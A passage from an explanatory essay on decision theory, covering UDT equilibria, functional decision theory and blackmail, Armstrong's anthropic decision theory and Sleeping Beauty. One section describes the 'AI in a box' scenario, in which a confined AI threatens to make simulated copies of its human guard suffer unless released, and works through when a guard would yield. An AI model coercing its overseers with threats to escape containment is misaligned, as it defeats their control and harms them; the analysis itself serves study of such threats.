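The defender, who posts as cousin_it, had explained in February 2018 why shared aims matter. The result in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* depends on all players having the same utility function. If one player could then gain by departing from the best plan, they would all gain, so the plan would not be the best. The sleepers' plan with q at 1/9 is stable if all ten care about the total, but not if each cares only about themselves.

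A stable plan can still be a bad one. In an example from the comments, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing button 1 is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone, but they would win twice as much if both pressed button 2.

The same gap can appear when one person must coordinate with themselves. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies a player who forgets earlier moves and so cannot tell some situations apart. It shows that a plan satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum exactly when it is an equilibrium for a player who reconsiders one choice at a time using causal decision theory. The best plan always satisfies these conditions, but worse plans can too.

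Cousin_it first suggested that a player could follow UDT without assuming that the others do. A commenter pointed out that this is a mistake if the others have already decided to do something else. If Bob is going to press button 1, Alice gets nothing by pressing button 2. Cousin_it agreed that it was more accurate to say a player is justified in assuming that the others follow UDT, but remained unsure about the whole idea.

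In the comments on Chris_Leong's follow-up post, the defender of UDT similarly argued that standard expected utility theory breaks down if you may forget which situation you are in. UDT can handle forgetting, the defender said, but it breaks down when there is more than one reference class, and you then need game theory. Chris_Leong replied that the standard theory's limits are openly stated, but UDT's did not seem to be stated anywhere outside that conversation.

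According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, games don't need a separate theory, and players should maximise expected utility as in any other decision. A selfish sleeper can do this by estimating how likely the others are to press button 2, and pressing it only if that probability is below 2/9. But if all ten sleepers reason this way, they need some way to predict one another, which the rule does not provide.

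UDT does not supply one either. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that a follower of UDT tries to choose a policy before learning anything about the other players. In Chicken this works well against someone who updates, because that person sees the commitment and swerves. But two followers of UDT must each commit without seeing what the other has done, so the game becomes a race to make "the most uninformed decision". When two sleepers take their chance of candy and eight press button 1, each of the ten would rather be one of the two, so each has a reason to commit first.

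The post also questions whether separate people can share the view from before the experiment. One person planning for all their own future situations has a single set of starting beliefs, but different people may start with different ones. The ten sleepers avoid this difficulty only because the experimenter has told them all the same rules. One commenter doubted that any one strategy could be best against every possible opponent, and preferred to extend UDT one small, precise problem at a time.

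## Threats against copies, and Stuart Armstrong's approach

Stuart Armstrong posted *The AI in a box boxes you* on LessWrong on 2 February 2010, eight years before Chris_Leong posted the genie puzzle. It describes an artificial intelligence whose makers have confined it so that it can reach the world only through a human guard. The AI uses copies of the guard in a threat to get itself released. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* includes this threat among the more speculative ways such a system might get out.

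The threatener says that unless you comply, it will create many copies of you, each starting in your present state of mind, and make them suffer. It then asks how sure you are that you are not one of them.

### Updating under a threat

Suppose there are 1,000 copies. Each copy loses 100 by refusing and nothing by complying, while the original loses 10,000 by complying. If the copies already exist, someone who updates assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001 to being a copy. If they are selfish, refusing has an expected loss of about 99.9. Complying has an expected loss of only about 10, because there is a 1 in 1,001 chance that they are the original, so they comply.

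The timing of the copying matters. If the threatener makes the copies only after the original has refused, anyone who complies must be the original and loses the full 10,000. A selfish follower of EDT compares that with the 99.9 for refusing, and refuses. But someone who adds up everybody's welfare complies in both versions, because the copies lose 100,000 in total if the original refuses.

The genie's copies suffer if you reach for a prize, while the threatener's copies suffer if you refuse. A reputation for choosing eggs doesn't bring you more genies, but a reputation for giving in to threats may bring you more of them, because the threatener, unlike the genie, profits if you give in.

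### How often each policy attracts threats

A follower of UDT judges a policy from before any threat, so they also have to consider how often each policy attracts one. Let r₀ be the chance that someone threatens a person who would refuse and then carries out the threat. Let r₁ be the chance that someone threatens a person who would comply. If there are N copies, each suffers T, and yielding costs K, then refusing has an expected cost of r₀·N·T and complying has an expected cost of r₁·K. Refusing is better when

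r₀ · N · T < r₁ · K.

With 1,000 copies, T at 100 and K at 10,000, refusing is the better policy only if r₀ is less than a tenth of r₁. If a complier has an even chance of receiving a threat, the expected loss from complying is 5,000. The expected loss from refusing is 1,000 if threateners punish 1 per cent of refusers, which makes refusing better, but it rises to 10,000 if they punish 10 per cent, which makes refusing worse.

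Only threats that are carried out count towards r₀. If threateners approach a fifth of refusers but punish only one in ten of those, r₀ is 2 per cent. Once you have refused, making the copies suffer won't get the threatener what it wanted from you, so it has a reason to follow through only if it enjoys doing so or wants others to believe its next threat.

The threatener also chooses N. If it can make a million copies instead of a thousand, r₀ must be below one ten-thousandth of r₁. A plan to refuse small threats and yield to large ones fails against a threatener who knows the plan, because it will name a number above your limit. Giving each copy's welfare a weight below 1 makes the threat easier to refuse, but the threatener can offset this with more copies.

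The argument for refusing fails against a threatener that ignores incentives. Such a threatener might threaten everyone, or be unable to tell who would refuse. If it always carries out its threats, r₀ equals r₁, and refusing is better only when N·T is less than K. Here N·T is 100,000 and K is 10,000, so complying is better.

Suppose all threateners would threaten a complier, but only those who ignore incentives would threaten a refuser. With these numbers, you should refuse only if fewer than one in ten threateners ignore incentives. The genie ignores incentives. It makes its offer whatever you are disposed to wish for, so a policy of asking for the perfect life doesn't keep it away.

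### Blackmail and functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply similar reasoning to a threat with a single victim. In functional decision theory (FDT), you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results, given that other people may be predicting or computing the same function.

In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor and starts it only if she foresees that you will pay. You receive her letter and must decide whether to pay.

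Under causal decision theory (CDT), you judge an act by what it causes. The program is already running, so a follower of CDT pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and so does a follower of EDT. A follower of FDT reasons that if their decision procedure led to paying, the blackmailer would start the program and they would lose $1,000, but if it led to refusing, she would not start it. So they refuse, even after receiving the letter.

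Yudkowsky and Soares then allow the blackmailer to make mistakes. If 0.09 per cent of the time she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100, and a follower of FDT would pay. (The paper gives this rate as 0.011 per cent, apparently by mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.) The break-even error rate is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. This is the inequality for threats against copies with one victim.

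Schwarz calls the advice to refuse "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Refusers may receive fewer threats, but once you have received one, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table", and you do much worse by refusing than by paying.

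One commenter replied that if the blackmailer is infallible, no refuser ever faces this choice, and that if she is fallible, refusers face it so rarely that they still do better overall. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population, but thought the right test was how well the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, the threats a refuser never received don't count. Schwarz admitted that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

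Another commenter pointed out that a follower of FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If the blackmailer demands $1, the threatened harm is $100,000, and payers always receive the threat, FDT recommends refusing only if fewer than one in 100,000 refusers receives it. Schwarz replied that the objection still applies to a blackmailer who is reliable enough. This is true, but she has to be so reliable that refusing prevents almost all the blackmail.

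A third reply is closer to the threat against copies. A commenter quoted a LessWrong user who argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of you. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. It would be harder to be sure you were real if the blackmailer made her forecast by running a conscious simulation of you. If you were the simulation, your refusal would protect the real you from blackmail.

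But a selfish simulation might not care what happens to the real victim. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises this possibility for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. In one version, you don't know whether you are the real participant or the predictor's simulation. If you wouldn't care about the real participant as a simulation, your choice matters to you only if you are real. In that case, the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both boxes gets you more. Likewise, a selfish person who might be the blackmailer's simulation has no reason to refuse for the real victim's sake.

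Schwarz would get people to resist blackmail by changing what they care about. If someone is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT tells them to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to try. The same change would help against the threat to copies. If pride added more than 90,000 to the cost of yielding, K would be above 100,000, and refusing would be better even against a threatener who ignores incentives, but only until the threatener made more copies.

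### Deciding without the probability of being a copy

Armstrong later proposed anthropic decision theory (ADT), in which you choose what to do without first working out how likely you are to be one copy or another. You use only probabilities that everyone accepts, such as a fair coin's 1/2, along with what the agents care about and how their decisions are connected. Part of the motivation is that anthropic probabilities don't determine what to do by themselves, since a follower of EDT who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a follower of CDT who uses SIA.

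The main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

Let the price be £x. If Beauty cares about the total welfare of her waking selves, she counts a loss of x on heads and two gains of 1 − x on tails. Buying is worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about their average welfare, the gain on tails is only 1 − x, so buying is worth 1/2 − x and she should pay no more than £1/2.

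A selfish Beauty's price depends on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong shows this with two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, each equally likely, and on tails both do. A selfish Beauty ignores Snow White's winnings on tails. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person has her mind. If she is "physically" selfish, she doesn't care what happens on heads if Snow White is the one who exists.

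| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying on heads | Value of buying on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself (psychological) | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself (physical) | −x/2 on average | 1 − x | £2/3 |

These prices match the probabilities of tails under SIA (2/3) and SSA (1/2), although Beauty hasn't used either rule. She also avoids the double counting that comes from combining SIA with EDT, which would have led her to pay up to 80p.

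If Beauty averages over other people as well as her waking selves, her price rises to £4/7 (about 57p) with one bystander and about 65p with ten. Under SSA, adding one bystander to the reference class in the coin case likewise raises the probability of tails to 4/7. Armstrong therefore compares choosing a reference class to choosing whose welfare to average. This makes the choice a question about Beauty's values rather than about what to believe, though it doesn't tell her whom to include.

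The prices for a selfish Beauty have weaker support than the others. When Beauty's waking selves share her aims, Armstrong can argue that she would have bound them to the best plan before going to sleep. Selfish selves don't share aims, because each wants the money for herself, so Armstrong needs another principle: agents should make the same decision whenever they have the same possible joint decisions and payoffs. He concedes that a CDT follower could object that this amounts to assuming EDT.

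Armstrong extends ADT to people who aren't identical through a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how two people's decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. If two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma both believe they will decide alike, they both stay silent, which makes the belief true. If they both believe they will make opposite choices, they both confess, which makes the belief false. A follower of ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who will do the same, then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given that linking. Semi-clones can do this even though their memories differ.

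### Applying the theory to the genie and the threatener

Everyone who hears the genie's offer can accept the linking "we will all make the same wish". There is no coin toss, so each wish has only one possible outcome. Followers of ADT who care about total or average welfare ask for eggs, as they would under UDT.

The theory doesn't give a selfish person such a clear answer. When the coin lands tails, both of Beauty's waking selves win the same amount, so a selfish Beauty doesn't need to know which one she is. But when everyone asks the genie for the perfect life, the original does very well and the copies suffer. A selfish person can't value that outcome without some probability of being the original, which is the kind of probability ADT was meant to avoid. With the extra assumption that they are equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people, they should ask for eggs.

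Physical selfishness makes this harder. When the genie foresees eggs, only one person hears the offer, and that person is always the original. By contrast, if the coin lands heads, Beauty and Snow White are equally likely to exist. The original therefore prefers the perfect life, while each copy would rather not exist than suffer. Any way of linking their decisions so that they all make the same wish favours one side. Armstrong leaves out such bargaining, and says that ADT is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating. One could ask them to choose as if they didn't know which of the 1,001 people they were, but some of those people exist only under one of the wishes. Armstrong doubts that people can also choose as if they didn't know whether they exist.

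A commitment made the day before the genie arrives doesn't solve this either. In Armstrong's account, people can bind their future copies only if the copies will share their preferences, and selfish copies won't.

Against the threatener, the inequality r₀·N·T < r₁·K applies to a follower of ADT who cares about total welfare. Someone who cares about average welfare may answer differently. Suppose again that the threatener makes the copies only after a refusal. With 1,000 copies, a punished refusal lowers the average by about 99.9, while yielding lowers it by 10,000 because the original is the only person there. This person refuses unless r₀ is at least about 100 times r₁, so they refuse even a threatener who ignores incentives. Making more copies doesn't change this, because the average loss never exceeds 100. But this protection depends on treating the suffering of a million people as hardly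 worse than that of a thousand.
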